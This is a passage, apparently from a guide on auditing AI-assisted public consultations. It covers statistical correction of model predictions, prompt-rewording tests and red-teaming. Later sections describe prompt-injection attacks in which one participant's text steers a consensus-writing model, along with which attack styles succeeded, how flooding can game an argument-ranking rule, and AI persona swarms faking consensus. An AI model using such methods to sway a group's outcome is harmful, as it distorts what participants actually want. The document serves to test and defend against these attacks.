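If the model must pass an equivalence test in every group, a bad model is unlikely to pass, but a good one usually fails too when there are many groups. With an 80% chance of passing in each of 20 groups, it would pass in all of them only about 1% of the time. The auditor should name a few important groups in advance and treat unexpected results in other groups as tentative until they are checked with new answers.

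### Correcting predictions with real answers

An auditor who has collected real answers can also use them to correct a published approval figure. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced a method for this that requires no assumptions about how the model works. Suppose a model has predicted whether each of 1,000 participants would approve a statement, and the auditor asks a random 100 of them to vote:

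1. The average prediction for all 1,000 participants is 68% approval.
2. For the 100 who voted, the average prediction is 70%, but only 61% approve. The model has overstated their approval by 9 points.
3. Subtracting those 9 points from 68% gives a corrected estimate of 59%.

The votes alone would have given 61%. The corrected estimate is lower because the model predicted that the 100 voters were slightly more favourable than participants in general.

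That adjustment only helps if the model can tell favourable participants from unfavourable ones. When its predictions are poor, the original method can be less precise than the votes alone. *PPI++* (2023) therefore adds a weight, λ, which it chooses from the data:

estimate = average vote − λ × (average prediction for voters − average prediction for everyone)

With λ = 1, this gives the 59% above. With λ = 0, it ignores the predictions and gives 61%.

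The method requires that the voters be a random sample of the people the estimate describes, and that the organiser has not used their votes to train or tune the model. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (Krsteski, Russo and colleagues, 2025) tested how to divide 1,000 human answers between training and correction. The error was lowest with 200 for training and 800 for correction.

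They also tried the correction on survey questions about diet, living standards and the US Supreme Court, with 100 human answers to each. The models were small and are now old. Without correction, four ways of generating answers missed the true average by between 35% and 86%, averaged over the three questions. With a tuned weight, the errors fell to between 3% and 5%. But the predictions added little precision: at best, they helped as much as collecting 14% more human answers would have. With λ fixed at 1, the estimates were always less precise than those from the human answers alone.

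Applying a single correction to everyone can also increase the error for some groups. On the diet question, it reduced one model's error for men from 13.9% to 8.7% but raised its error for women from 4.6% to 7.3%. Correcting each group separately would require enough human answers from each group.

The correction changes the estimated average but leaves the errors in the individual predictions. The algorithm uses those predictions to choose statements, so the correction does not improve the slate.

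### How many human answers predictions can replace

An organiser may be able to use predictions to collect fewer human answers, but the reduction is limited. Wang and colleagues show that, for an average, predictions can reduce the variance of the estimate by at most a fraction ρ², where ρ is the correlation between predictions and answers. A correlation of 0.2 allows a reduction of up to 4%, and a correlation of 0.5 allows up to 25%.

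A model is "statistically substitutable" for some of the human answers if its predictions can make up for the precision lost by leaving those answers out, without making the result invalid. In one test, each of 12 experiments in Twin-2K-500 was assumed to have recruited only 90% of its planned participants. Making up for the missing 10% requires a correlation of about 0.32 between predictions and human answers, and the highest was 0.26. The predictions failed in all 500 repetitions for every experiment.

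In the easier test, about how Democrats and Republicans see each other, a correction based on 500 human answers reduced the average gap between GPT-5.4's predictions and the survey results from 26 points to about 4. But the largest gain in precision among the six models was 6.9%, even under favourable assumptions.

In that test, the researchers learned the correction from one group of respondents and applied it to predictions for another group, who had never answered the questions, so nobody can tell whether the corrected figures were right. An organiser who corrects this year's predictions with last year's answers would face the same problem.

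### When people decline to answer

A random sample stops being random if some people in it refuse to answer. In *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?*, Tigre and Souto (2026) propose deciding separately for each subgroup whether to trust a model's predictions, correct them or not use them. Trusting the predictions requires real answers from the subgroup, and correcting them also requires a list of everyone invited, including those who declined.

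Tigre and Souto tested when correction works by hiding some of the answers in two complete datasets. When the chance of a missing answer depended only on known characteristics, such as age, the 95% confidence intervals contained the true average about 95% to 97% of the time. When it depended on the answer itself, the intervals contained the true average at most 4% of the time, and estimates of how warmly people felt towards political parties were off by more than 5 points on a 100-point scale.

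People who like the result of a consultation may be more willing to answer the auditor's questions, so those who respond may not represent all participants. Suppose 80 of 100 participants respond and 60 of them approve of a statement. The organiser could report 75% approval, but true approval among all 100 could be anywhere from 60% to 80%. Reporting that range requires no assumption about why the other 20 didn't respond.

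Tigre and Souto also found that the key terms in an earlier version of their correction cancelled out. Most of its apparent reduction in error, up to 99%, had come from the human answers. An auditor can catch this kind of mistake by comparing every corrected estimate with one based on the human answers alone.

### Matching the test to the use

The best model for one purpose can be a poor choice for another. D'Ecclesiis, Castellacci and Ahmadi (2026), in *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples*, separate three uses of simulated answers: predicting individuals, reproducing the overall distribution of opinion, and preserving patterns such as differences between age groups. They gave four models profiles of more than 10,000 real people and had them answer questions about AI as respondents to a 2024 EU survey. The table shows results from three of the models for general attitudes to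 AI, on a scale from 1 to 4. The random forest is a conventional method that learned from other respondents' real answers.

| | Typical error (root mean square) | Correlation | Ratio of spreads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.85 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.79 | 0.37 | 1.33 |

Claude was the most accurate language model at predicting individuals' opinions, but GPT-4.1 mini came closer to the real spread of opinion. Grok's answers varied too much, so more variety is not always better. Claude's lower error and higher correlation would matter more for choosing a statement's supporters. An organiser who wanted to show how divided the public is would have reason to prefer GPT-4.1 mini.

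On specific uses of AI at work, such as recruitment and monitoring, all four models predicted less favourable views than people held, by 0.26 to 0.69 on the same scale. The digital twins in the mega-study instead overstated people's acceptance of algorithmic hiring. These results don't contradict each other, because the questions, models and populations differed, but an auditor cannot assume that a model's bias will go in the same direction in the next consultation.

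### When a result expires

A finding meant to support future use can become outdated, unlike one about a finished consultation. Tigre and Souto limit findings for future use to the kind of question, model version, prompt, population and time that the test covered, and call for new checks after any significant change to these.

When only the model version changes, the auditor can start by running the old test inputs through the new version, which takes little effort. If the predictions are nearly identical, the earlier comparison still holds for those people and statements. Otherwise, the auditor can score the new predictions against the stored answers, as long as nobody has published those answers where the newer model could have learned them.

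Changes of opinion are harder to deal with because only the people themselves can reveal them. Random differences between people's earlier and later answers mostly cancel out in an average, but a real shift in opinion does not, so an auditor could mistake it for a model error.

Suppose the auditor collects votes six weeks after a consultation and finds that the model overstated approval by 8 points. The auditor can ask the same people to rate some of the consultation's original statements again. If approval of those statements has fallen by 6 points, model error may account for only about 2 of the 8 points, assuming that opinion on the new statements shifted by the same amount.

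An audit report could list the events that would end its validity, such as a new model version, a rewritten prompt, a different population or major news about the topic. A fixed expiry date would suit few topics, since views on chatbots may change faster than views on abortion. But the report should still set a deadline for repeating the human comparison, in case opinion shifts without an obvious cause.

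## Tests that reword the prompt or alter the input

A perturbation test changes the prompt or input in a way that should have a known effect on the prediction, then reruns the prediction. It requires few or no new answers from people, so an auditor can easily repeat it whenever the organiser changes the model or the prompt.

### Changes that should and should not matter

Suppose a participant in the chatbot consultation wrote, "Companies should delete my chats when I ask them to." The model predicts that she would give a 4, the top rating, to the statement "Users should be able to delete their data at any time." An auditor could try these changes:

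| Change | Example | Correct effect on the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Reword the instructions | "How well does this capture her opinion?" becomes "How closely does this match what she thinks?" | None |
| Reverse the options | The prompt lists the ratings from 4 down to 0 | None |
| Relabel the options | A to E replace 0 to 4 | None |
| Misspell the participant's text | "Companys shoud delete my chats when I ask them too" | None |
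| Negate the statement | "Users should not be able to delete their data" | A sharp fall |
| Reverse the participant's view | "Companies should keep my chats even if I ask them not to" | A sharp fall |

A failed test can prove an error without any human answers. Suppose the model predicts a 4 for the statement about deletion and a 1 for a rewording that means the same to the participant. Whatever she thinks, at least one prediction is wrong by two levels or more, which would disprove a claim that the rating error β is at most one level.

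Auditors can detect a model that only matches words by negating a statement, since the negated version shares nearly all its words with the original. A model that predicts high ratings for both versions has made a mistake, but low ratings for both can be correct. The scale measures how well a statement captures someone's opinion, and a person who mainly wants truthful answers may feel that neither version does.

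Auditors also need to be careful when reversing a participant's view. In the chatbot pilot, the prompt also contained the participant's ratings of other statements and her reasons for them. If the auditor reverses one sentence but leaves in a reason that contradicts it, there is no single correct prediction.

A few people should check that each rewording keeps the meaning. *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test* (Helm and Priebe, 2026) used 50 versions of "I'd like to buy a pair of sneakers" that a language model had written and checked. One was "I'm interested in buying a pair of running shoes", which does not mean quite the same thing. For tests of dialect, people who speak the dialect should write the altered text. Tessler and colleagues' warning about non-standard English makes such tests important, but the experiments below cover only spelling mistakes in the questions, not in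 anyone's opinions.

The auditor also needs to run the unchanged input more than once, because many models give different answers to an identical prompt. Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, simulated respondents to a US political survey with Qwen3.8-27B, an open model from Alibaba. Under seven common methods of simulating people, two answers to an identical prompt fell on opposite sides of the scale's midpoint in 14.9% to 18.1% of cases. Real respondents switched sides in 8.1% of cases when they answered again ten days later. Rewording the questions made the simulated answers even less reliable. With Google's Gemma-4-26B-A4B, however, nearly every method produced fewer switches than real people.

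If 15% of a model's answers change when the prompt and input stay the same, a rewording that changes 17% of them is very little evidence that the wording matters. The chatbot pilot avoided most of this noise because it used the average of the five possible ratings, weighted by their probabilities, as its prediction instead of drawing a single rating at random.

### How much reordering and rewording change the answers

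Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, changed questions in seven ways and put them to models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. Three of their question sets had correct answers, and three asked for opinions or values. They measured consistency as the share of a question's versions that received the model's most common answer. A model that answers "agree" to four versions out of five scores 0.8.

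| Change | Factual questions | Opinion questions | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of the options | 0.485 | 0.328 | 0.407 |
| Labels of the options | 0.827 | 0.771 | 0.799 |
| Format, such as spacing and capitals | 0.873 | 0.743 | 0.808 |
| Paraphrase | 0.938 | 0.888 | 0.913 |
| Spelling mistakes | 0.938 | 0.917 | 0.927 |
| Logically equivalent instructions | 0.943 | 0.928 | 0.935 |
| Synonyms | 0.938 | 0.933 | 0.936 |

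Opinion questions were less stable under every kind of change, although the gap almost disappears for synonyms.

The figures for option order need some caution. Kamal and colleagues tracked the correct answer as it moved around the list, but opinion questions have no correct answer, and their description doesn't make clear how they matched the options for those. If they compared letters instead of meanings, a model that always chose "agree" would have looked inconsistent, because "agree" was A in one version and D in another. Even the 0.485 for factual questions is surprisingly low, since a model that knows the answer should find it in any position. An auditor should match each letter to its option before comparing answers across versions.

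Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, found that flipping the answer scale had a large effect. They had Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, answer the World Values Survey as a member of each of ten demographic groups, and they flipped the scale for a random half of the answers. Flipping it moved the average answer by 17% to 23% of the scale's length, depending on the group, which would be 0.7 to 0.9 of a level on the chatbot pilot's scale from 0 to 4. The model seemed to favour options later in the list. For a version fine-tuned on Reddit posts from the same groups, the average answer moved by 13% to 30% of the scale's length.

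To reduce the bias, Williams and colleagues used each order for half the answers. This helps with averages, but it can't restore information the model never used. If a model always picks the last option, averaging over both orders gives every participant a 2 for every statement.

In *QSTN* (Kreutner, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2025), reversing the answer options left 50% of Llama-3.3-70B's answers fully stable, compared with 8% for the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. Paraphrasing the questions left 66% and 16% fully stable, respectively. Llama-3.1-8B chose the same option more than 20 times as often when it came last as when it came first.

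The number of questions in a prompt can also matter. Kreutner and colleagues used language models to predict how warmly 7,530 survey respondents felt towards various social groups, on a scale from 0 to 100. Llama-3.3-70B's average error was about the same whether it answered the 16 questions one at a time (17.9 points) or all together (17.7). But answering them together brought the distribution of its answers within each subgroup about 8% closer to the real one. For Gemma-3-4B, answering them together moved the distribution further from the real one. An organiser who switches to one long prompt to save money should therefore repeat the tests.

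### Why some studies found small effects

*AuAu* (Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich, 2026) measured how far 17 models agreed with authoritarian statements. Reversing the options changed the average score by only about 0.03. *Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models* (Antelmi, Galdeman and colleagues, 2026) had six small open models rate tweets and news extracts. A different prompt changed the exact ratings but left the main patterns broadly the same.

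Model size explains some of the disagreement between studies. In *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models*, Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025) scored the stability of open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, where higher scores mean greater stability. The larger models were generally more stable when the options changed order, and Llama-3.1-70B scored highest, at 0.925. This advantage disappeared under paraphrase. Llama-3.1-70B scored 0.677 and Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.730, while the small and large Qwen models both scored 0.800.

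A model's size does not reliably predict its sensitivity to option order either. In the *QSTN* results, 68% of Mistral-7B's answers stayed the same when the options were reversed, compared with 50% for a Llama model ten times as large. The studies that found small effects also included small models.

The choice of measure probably explains more. The questionnaires in *AuAu* contain both authoritarian statements and statements that oppose authoritarianism. Suppose there are equally many of each, and a model always chooses the last option. Reversing the options then switches all its answers from agreement to disagreement, but its score stays at 50%.

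Averages can hide changes in a consultation too. If reversing the order of the options raises 30 of 100 predicted ratings by one level and lowers another 30 by the same amount, 60 predictions have changed but the average has not. An auditor checking the slate needs the share of individual predictions that changed as well as the average change.

The task also matters, as the gap between factual and opinion questions suggests. In most of these experiments, a model answered as itself or as somebody with a few listed characteristics. A model in a consultation works from the participant's own words, which may keep its predictions steadier. That is a reason to test the organiser's system with its prompt and real participants' texts. Most of the models in these studies are also out of date.

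### Changes that should move the prediction

Bernardelle and colleagues also tested a change that should have shifted the models' answers in a known direction. They gave seven models short descriptions of 200,000 invented people and added either "right-authoritarian" or "left-libertarian" to each. The models then answered the Political Compass Test, which places people on an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from libertarian to authoritarian.

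The label "right-authoritarian" moved every model in the intended direction on both axes. But "left-libertarian" moved three of the four smaller models to the right on the economic axis. Qwen2.5-7B moved further right with this label (2.83 points) than with "right-authoritarian" (1.59 points). All three models with at least 70 billion parameters moved left, as intended.

The smaller models may have misinterpreted the word "libertarian", since many people associate it with free markets. If so, the test itself was part of the problem. A plain opinion, such as "Companies should never keep my chats", is less likely to be misread than a political label.

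A prediction can also shift in a plausible direction but by too much. Antelmi and colleagues told their models to act as a left-leaning or right-leaning social media user. For tweets about the war in Ukraine that used techniques such as slogans and name-calling, the estimated average rating was 2.4 out of 5 for left-leaning users and 3.4 for right-leaning ones. For other tweets, the estimate was about 3.4 for both. The study had no human ratings to show how large the difference should have been.

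An organiser who includes participants' political views in the prompt could cause a similar effect. The auditor could test for this by taking a participant who has said exactly what should happen to chat logs and changing only the party the prompt gives for her. The prediction for a statement about chat logs should barely move. If it moves by a whole level, the model is relying more on a stereotype than on what she wrote.

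### When a rewording moves everyone at once

Suppose an organiser wants to know whether participants would prefer statement A or B. Because predictions depend on wording, the organiser writes several versions of each statement and averages the predictions. This is sensible, but Helm and Priebe show that a standard significance test can then be badly misleading.

One study had ten models play shoppers who said whether they would buy a product. It split rewordings of a sentence about sneakers into two halves and compared the halves as if they were different messages, so any "preference" between them was a false alarm. A test at the usual 5% level should raise a false alarm about 5% of the time, but the sign test did so more than 80% of the time in some settings. With 50 shoppers, the rate for each of nine models was between 31% and 72%, and the tenth model answered yes to everything.

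With 50 participants, the sign test works like this:

1. Average each participant's predicted ratings over the versions of A and over the versions of B, and note which average is higher.
2. Count how many participants come out in favour of A. If there is no real preference and the participants are independent of each other, this is like tossing 50 coins. The expected count is 25, with a standard deviation of √50/2, or 3.5.
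3. Report a preference if at least 33 participants favour the same statement. Fair coins would be this lopsided only about 3% of the time.

The mistake is to assume that the participants' predicted preferences are independent. Suppose one version of A contains the word "guarantee", and the model raises every participant's predicted rating because of it. If each of the 50 participants now has a 70% chance of favouring A, there is a 78% chance that at least 33 of them will, even if A and B mean the same thing. With 500 participants, the test would almost always report a preference, because a larger sample measures the effect of "guarantee" more precisely.

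Helm and Priebe estimate that 9% to 48% of the variation from rewording was common to all the simulated shoppers, depending on the model. This common shift is a problem only when it differs between A and B. In their formal model, each rewording shifts both messages equally, so the shift cancels out. It did not cancel out in their experiment, because the two halves contained different sentences. An auditor can make the shift more likely to cancel by making the same change for both statements where possible, for example by using the same reworded instructions.

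Their solution is a permutation test that treats each rewording, not each participant, as one piece of evidence. Suppose an auditor uses five rewordings and averages the predicted difference between A and B over all participants for each one:

| Rewording | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A minus B, in rating levels | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.18 |

If there were no real preference, each difference would be just as likely to have the opposite sign. The auditor therefore computes the average under every combination of plus and minus signs. Five rewordings give 2<sup>5</sup>, or 32, combinations. The p-value is the share of combinations whose average is at least as far from zero as the observed average. A shift common to all participants now affects one number out of five, instead of every coin. In the sneaker experiment, this test raised false alarms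 between 1% and 8% of the time for the nine models whose answers varied.

In the example, only two of the 32 combinations, the original and the one with every sign reversed, have an average at least 0.18 from zero. The p-value is therefore 2/32, or 0.0625, which is not significant at the 5% level even though all five rewordings favour A. This is the smallest p-value that five rewordings can give, even if every difference were three levels or the consultation had a million participants.

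| Rewordings | Sign combinations | Smallest possible p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 32 | 0.0625 |
| 6 | 64 | 0.031 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.002 |

Six rewordings can produce a significant result only if all six differences have the same sign. A test with ten can tolerate some disagreement. For example, if all ten differences are the same size and one has the opposite sign, the p-value is 22/1,024, or about 0.02.

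Helm and Priebe nevertheless report significant results with five rewordings, in up to 67% of trials for one model comparing sneakers with boots. Their procedure draws sign combinations at random, so a p-value can fall below 0.0625 by chance, but an auditor who lists all 32 combinations would never get one that low. According to one of their theorems, the test will detect any real difference with any fixed number of rewordings, given enough simulated people. That cannot be true for five rewordings at the 5% level.

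The practical advice to use more rewordings and fewer repeated answers to each, for the same total number of answers, still holds. With 50 simulated shoppers, Mistral's 8B model showed a significant preference in 67% of trials that used 20 rewordings with five answers each. With five rewordings and 20 answers each, the figure was 16%, and it would have been zero with a full list of combinations.

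### Stable predictions can still be wrong

Even a correct significance test describes only the model's output. In the same experiment, Mistral's 8B model favored sneakers and Qwen's 8B model favored boots. Testing more rewordings of the prompt would establish each result more firmly, but only data from real shoppers could show which model was right.

One method can give more stable scores than another but be less informative about how models behave. *AuAu* had models either choose from a fixed list of answers or respond in their own words, with other models rating the free responses. When the options changed order, the fixed-list scores were steadier, with a correlation of 0.93 between the two orders, against 0.73 for the free responses. But the fixed-list scores had almost no correlation (0.01) with how often the models expressed authoritarian views in realistic writing tasks, while the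 free-response scores had a correlation of 0.65. The last two correlations are very uncertain because the test covered only 14 models.

Making a model more consistent can make it less realistic. Bang and colleagues adjusted Qwen's probabilities so that each simulated person nearly always gave the likeliest answer. Four standard methods then became about as reliable as real people, but the simulated members of each party converged on the same pattern of answers. The error in how opinions on different issues went together rose to between 2.24 and 2.54. Before the adjustment, it was between 1.46 and 1.87 for the seven common methods. Two samples of real people differed by 1.10. The researchers got better results by giving each simulated person lasting quirks, such as being more conservative on taxes than others in their party. An organiser who tunes a system only to pass consistency tests could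 similarly get predictions that are stable because they ignore differences between participants.

People respond to wording and presentation too, so a model that never reacts to them would also be wrong. Williams and colleagues note that the order of options affects people's survey answers, though usually modestly. Bang and colleagues compared how news stories with different framings affected views on related government spending. Real people's views moved by 0.10 standard deviations on average, while those of Qwen's standard simulated people moved by 0.64. The model was still good at predicting which stories would have more effect on which views.

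When the wording might affect people's ratings, the auditor can show one version to half of a random sample and the other version to the rest. With 200 people in each half, and ratings with a standard deviation of one level, this measures the change in the average rating to within about 0.2 of a level. If people's ratings fall by 0.2 and the predictions fall by 0.9, the model overestimates the effect of the wording. If both fall by about the same amount, the model has passed a harder test than one that only requires its predictions to stay the same when the wording changes.

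## Tests of whether participants or organisers can steer the result

Red-teaming should show how far someone could move the published outcome away from what participants want, and what it would take to do so. A weakness that someone can exploit with a single sentence is more urgent than one that requires 30 accomplices.

### How to measure manipulation

The manipulator could be a participant, a coordinated group or the organiser, and the auditor needs a different measure for each.

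To test whether a participant can steer the result, the auditor runs the process with and without that participant's hostile text and measures the change in other people's predicted approval. The auditor leaves out the attacker's own ratings because anyone may change their own mind. If predicted approval of a statement among the other 99 participants rises from 60% to 72%, the attack has moved it by 12 points. As in a rewording test, the shift counts only if it is larger than the usual variation between runs. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (Zaghouani, 2026) proposes a similar check, so far untested, in which the system removes one contribution and writes the affected text again.

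To test whether a coordinated group can steer the result, the auditor measures how much of the slate changes as the group's share of participants grows. Some change is fair, unless the participants are fake. With five places on the slate, 20% of the participants can fairly claim one, so a group of that size has gained an unfair advantage only if it gets more than one.

The range of outcomes across defensible settings measures how far the organiser can steer the result. The auditor could report the lowest and highest predicted approval of the leading statement, and how often a different statement would have led.

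These measures show how far the result moved, but not whether it moved away from what people want. To find that out, the auditor needs the original participants to rate both slates, since an attack may have corrupted the model's predictions. The auditor also has to allow for changes in wording, because a model rarely writes the same statement twice. One solution is to keep the same candidate statements and rerun only the predictions and selection. The auditor can then let the model write new statements and have people judge whether the two slates differ in substance.

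### An attack by one participant

Gudiño-Rosero tested attacks by single participants, using opinions that people in the UK wrote for the Habermas Machine experiment in 2023. Each group had given three to six opinions on a policy question, on topics such as the minimum wage or climate change. The test covered 62 questions and worked as follows:

1. Seven small language models each wrote a consensus statement from a group's real opinions.
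2. The researchers replaced one opinion with an attack, and the models wrote the statement again. There were up to 80 variants of the attack, some supporting the policy and some opposing it.
3. A classifier labelled every statement as for the policy, against it or ambiguous.
4. The researchers kept the cases in which the original statement matched the group's majority view, which left 35,521 pairs of statements. They then counted how often the label changed.

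Ambiguous statements, which typically came from evenly divided groups, were the easiest to move:

| Original statement | Attack | Moved in the attacker's direction |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | For the policy | 79.2% |
| Against the policy | For the policy | 58% |
| Ambiguous | Against the policy | 49.2% |
| For the policy | Against the policy | 35.3% |

All seven models were more vulnerable when the original statement was ambiguous. This is a problem for consultations, because organisers tend to hold them on questions that divide people.

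Direct orders to the model and claims that agreement was impossible worked best. Emotional appeals, invented experts and invented statistics worked less well. The main weakness therefore seems to be that models treat a participant's text as instructions. In nearly every model, attacks that would suit right-wing unionist parties succeeded more often than attacks that would suit left-wing parties favouring independence. An auditor who tests attacks in only one political direction could miss the direction in which the model is more vulnerable.

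The percentages probably overstate the effect of the attacks, for two reasons. In a group split two against two, replacing an opponent with a supporter would tip the result under any fair procedure. The researchers also kept only the original statements that matched the majority, and some of those would have changed on a second run without any attack. To separate these effects, an auditor could rerun the original opinions, then run a version that replaces the same opinion with a plain, honest one on the attacker's side. Only change beyond what both comparisons show would be due to the attack.

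### What the defences achieved

The researchers tried to protect one of the models, Meta's LLaMA 3.1 8B, by adding three defences in turn. They measured the share of statements that no longer had the right direction:

| Defence | Wrong direction |
|---|---|
| None | 57.9% |
| A detector that deletes suspected attacks | 47.7% |
| Also converting each opinion into a position and a list of reasons | 41.6% |
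| Also training the model to count the positions before it writes | 20.2% |

The detector caught 99.3% of the attacks and flagged no genuine opinions, yet it helped surprisingly little. In nearly all of the remaining failures, the attack had been deleted before it reached the model. The missing vote doesn't explain these failures either, because the researchers recalculated the majority without it. They say that ordinary models are bad at counting opinions, and poor counting may well account for much of the original 57.9%.

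Gudiño-Rosero concludes that reasoning, or working through intermediate steps before answering, makes these systems more robust. The evidence comes mainly from the defences. The detector is a reasoning model, but on its own it did about as well as two defences without reasoning, which left 46% to 47% of statements wrong. The big improvement came from training LLaMA to list each participant's position, work out the majority and only then write. Giving a model a calculator for the count left 29.6% wrong. One of the seven undefended models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B, is a reasoning model, and it too was more vulnerable when the original statement was ambiguous. These results support making a model count explicitly, but they are weaker evidence that any reasoning model will resist attacks.

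The full defence also changed the direction of about 15% of statements when nobody was attacking. Gudiño, Contet and colleagues (2025) broke this rate down by the balance of opinion in an earlier version of the study, *Prompt Injection Vulnerability of Consensus Generating Applications in Digital Democracy*. The rate was mostly below 20% but exceeded 50% for groups that leaned moderately against a policy. When opinion was almost evenly split, the detector and the lists of reasons were sometimes worse than no defence. An auditor should therefore test a defence on groups with different balances of opinion, both with and without an attack.

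The study has limited relevance to approval predictions because it tested models that write statements. A model that writes for a group receives everyone's opinions together, so one hostile text can affect the statement for all of them. In the chatbot pilot, GPT-4 predicted each person's ratings from that person's answers alone. An attack on that step could change only the attacker's own predicted ratings, unless the candidate statement contained the attack. A system that predicts several people's ratings in one prompt lacks this protection. An auditor can easily test this by adding a hostile text and checking whether anyone else's predictions change.

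The UK study also left out the later stages of the Habermas Machine, in which group members could have objected to a distorted statement. All seven models are far less capable than the best current ones, which may resist these attacks better.

### Flooding a system with a published rule

Syed, Zanker and Silaghi (2026), in *Rules Before Oracles*, studied coordinated groups in a system that has no language model choosing what voters see. People submit arguments for and against a proposal, and each voter sees up to 20 from each side. A published rule chooses them by adding up endorsements:

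score = own endorsements + 0.5 × endorsements of the arguments it supports + 0.5 × endorsements of the arguments it rebuts

In their example about extending a night-bus network, an argument that the extra buses would cost little has 12 endorsements. It rebuts a cost objection that has 39 endorsements, so its score is 12 + 0.5 × 39 = 31.5.

An attacker can exploit what Syed and colleagues call the flat weighting by writing an argument and linking it to a very popular one. If the popular argument has 200 endorsements, the link is worth 100 points. Their alternative multiplies a link's value by the number of different people who asserted the link, divided by the number who have voted on that side. If one person asserted the link and 500 have voted, the same link is worth 0.2 points.

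They simulated an electorate of 1,000 in which a hostile group flooded the system with arguments that all gave the same few reasons. They measured coverage, the share of all the reasons submitted so far that appeared in a voter's selection. According to their summary, a group making up a quarter of the electorate cut coverage from 0.81 to 0.34 under the flat weighting, and only to 0.44 under the alternative. Their detailed results for a group that size are worse, and the figures in the summary match groups of 15% and 20%:

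| Hostile share | Flat weighting | Weighting by number of people |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| 5% | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| 10% | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| 15% | 0.34 | 0.52 |
| 20% | 0.27 | 0.44 |
| 25% | 0.22 | 0.37 |

An audit of a slate could use a table like this one to show what each additional attacker achieves. Under the flat weighting, the first 5% do more damage than the next 10% do under the alternative. Average coverage also hides some of the harm. With 15% hostile voters and the better weighting, it is 0.52, but 58% of voters see less than half of the reasons on at least one side.

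To check whether the damage came from the number of arguments or from their sameness, Syed and colleagues also simulated attackers who wrote just as much but gave varied reasons. With a quarter of the electorate hostile and the better weighting, coverage fell only to 0.75, so sameness caused about 85% of the loss. Working in teams of 50 that all backed the same argument didn't help the attackers either, because it left them with fewer arguments to flood the system with, and coverage recovered to 0.76.

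Varied text could do more harm in a consultation that counts people. Ruhr-Uni-Bochum's *AI “swarms” could fake public consensus and quietly distort democracy* summarises a warning in the journal *Science* about groups of AI-run personas that adapt to a community and make the public appear to agree. If 25 such personas joined 100 real participants, they would make up a fifth of the total and could claim one of five places on the slate, however accurate the model's predictions were. The simulation's results also depend on nobody being able to vote under several identities.

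### What a rule gains and loses when anyone can recompute it

If the rule and records are public, a voter who suspects bias can recalculate the selection. The dispute is then about whether an endorsement count is wrong, a link is wrong, or the rule is a bad one. Syed and colleagues set out seven criteria that an auditor can check. For example, the rule must not depend on the arguments' wording, so replacing every argument's text with a code should leave the selection unchanged. Coordinated links also remain in the public record, where others can find them.

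Without an attack, the rule covered only about 0.03 less of the reasons than a procedure that could identify the reasons in each argument would have. But attackers can also read the rule. When a quarter of the electorate was hostile, a random selection covered 0.44 of the reasons and the rule covered 0.37, although the random selection contained far fewer of the arguments that voters had endorsed. The rule may also disadvantage minorities, because their arguments collect fewer endorsements, but Syed and colleagues have not tested this. The rule also requires public records of who endorsed what, which participants in a consultation on abortion may not want.

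All of these results come from simulated voters, so the sizes of the effects may not hold for real ones. An organiser who uses a language model could still adopt part of the approach by publishing the table of predicted ratings, without names. Anyone could then rerun the selection algorithm and confirm that those ratings produce the chosen slate, but they would still have to trust the ratings themselves.

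### Strategic exaggeration

Participants can also influence the result without attacking the model, by misstating what they want. Suppose six people rate three statements from 0 to 4, and the slate has two places, so each statement needs three people:

| | Privacy | Truthfulness | User control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gina | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Hugo | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Ines | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Jon | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Kim | 0 | 2 | 3 |
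| Leo | 0 | 2 | 3 |

If the model predicts these ratings correctly, the algorithm picks privacy first and assigns it to Gina, Hugo and Ines. It picks user control second, because Jon, Kim and Leo all rate it at least 2.

Now suppose Gina writes that she doesn't care about privacy, and the model predicts a 0. The algorithm still picks privacy first but assigns it to Hugo, Ines and Jon. Gina stays in the pool with Kim and Leo, so the second place goes to truthfulness. She now likes both statements on the slate, while Kim and Leo get a statement they rate 2 instead of one they rate 3.

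The model correctly predicted the ratings of the person Gina pretended to be. Misreporting preferences can also help voters in ordinary elections. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) cites the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which covers deterministic rules that choose one winner from ranked votes. If there are at least three options, any of them can win, and no single voter always determines the winner, then in some situations a voter can gain by misreporting their preferences. The theorem doesn't directly cover slates, but Gina's case shows that misreporting can affect them too.

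An auditor can distinguish an attack on the model from exaggeration by having someone restate the suspicious text as a plain opinion and running the process again. The effect will remain if it came from the opinion itself and disappear if it depended on how the text acted on the model. A second sign of an attack is that it changes the predictions for other people even when the candidate statements stay the same. Gina's false opinion did not do this. It changed the slate by changing her own predicted ratings, while those of the other five people stayed the same.

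Neither check can show whether an opinion is sincere, and asking Gina to rate the statements again wouldn't settle it, because she has the same reason to mislead as long as her answer could affect the result. The auditor can instead measure how much a participant could gain by exaggerating. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues define a profitable misreport as one that gives a voter an outcome they truly prefer to the outcome of voting honestly. They propose testing language models as voters in elections small enough for a computer to try every possible vote. An auditor could do something similar with invented participants whose true preferences are known. Six ratings on the chatbot pilot's five-level scale allow 5<sup>6</sup>, or 15,625, combinations, so a computer could try them all if the auditor entered the ratings directly into the selection algorithm. The auditor would need to use a sample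 of written opinions, because there are too many possible ones to try them all.

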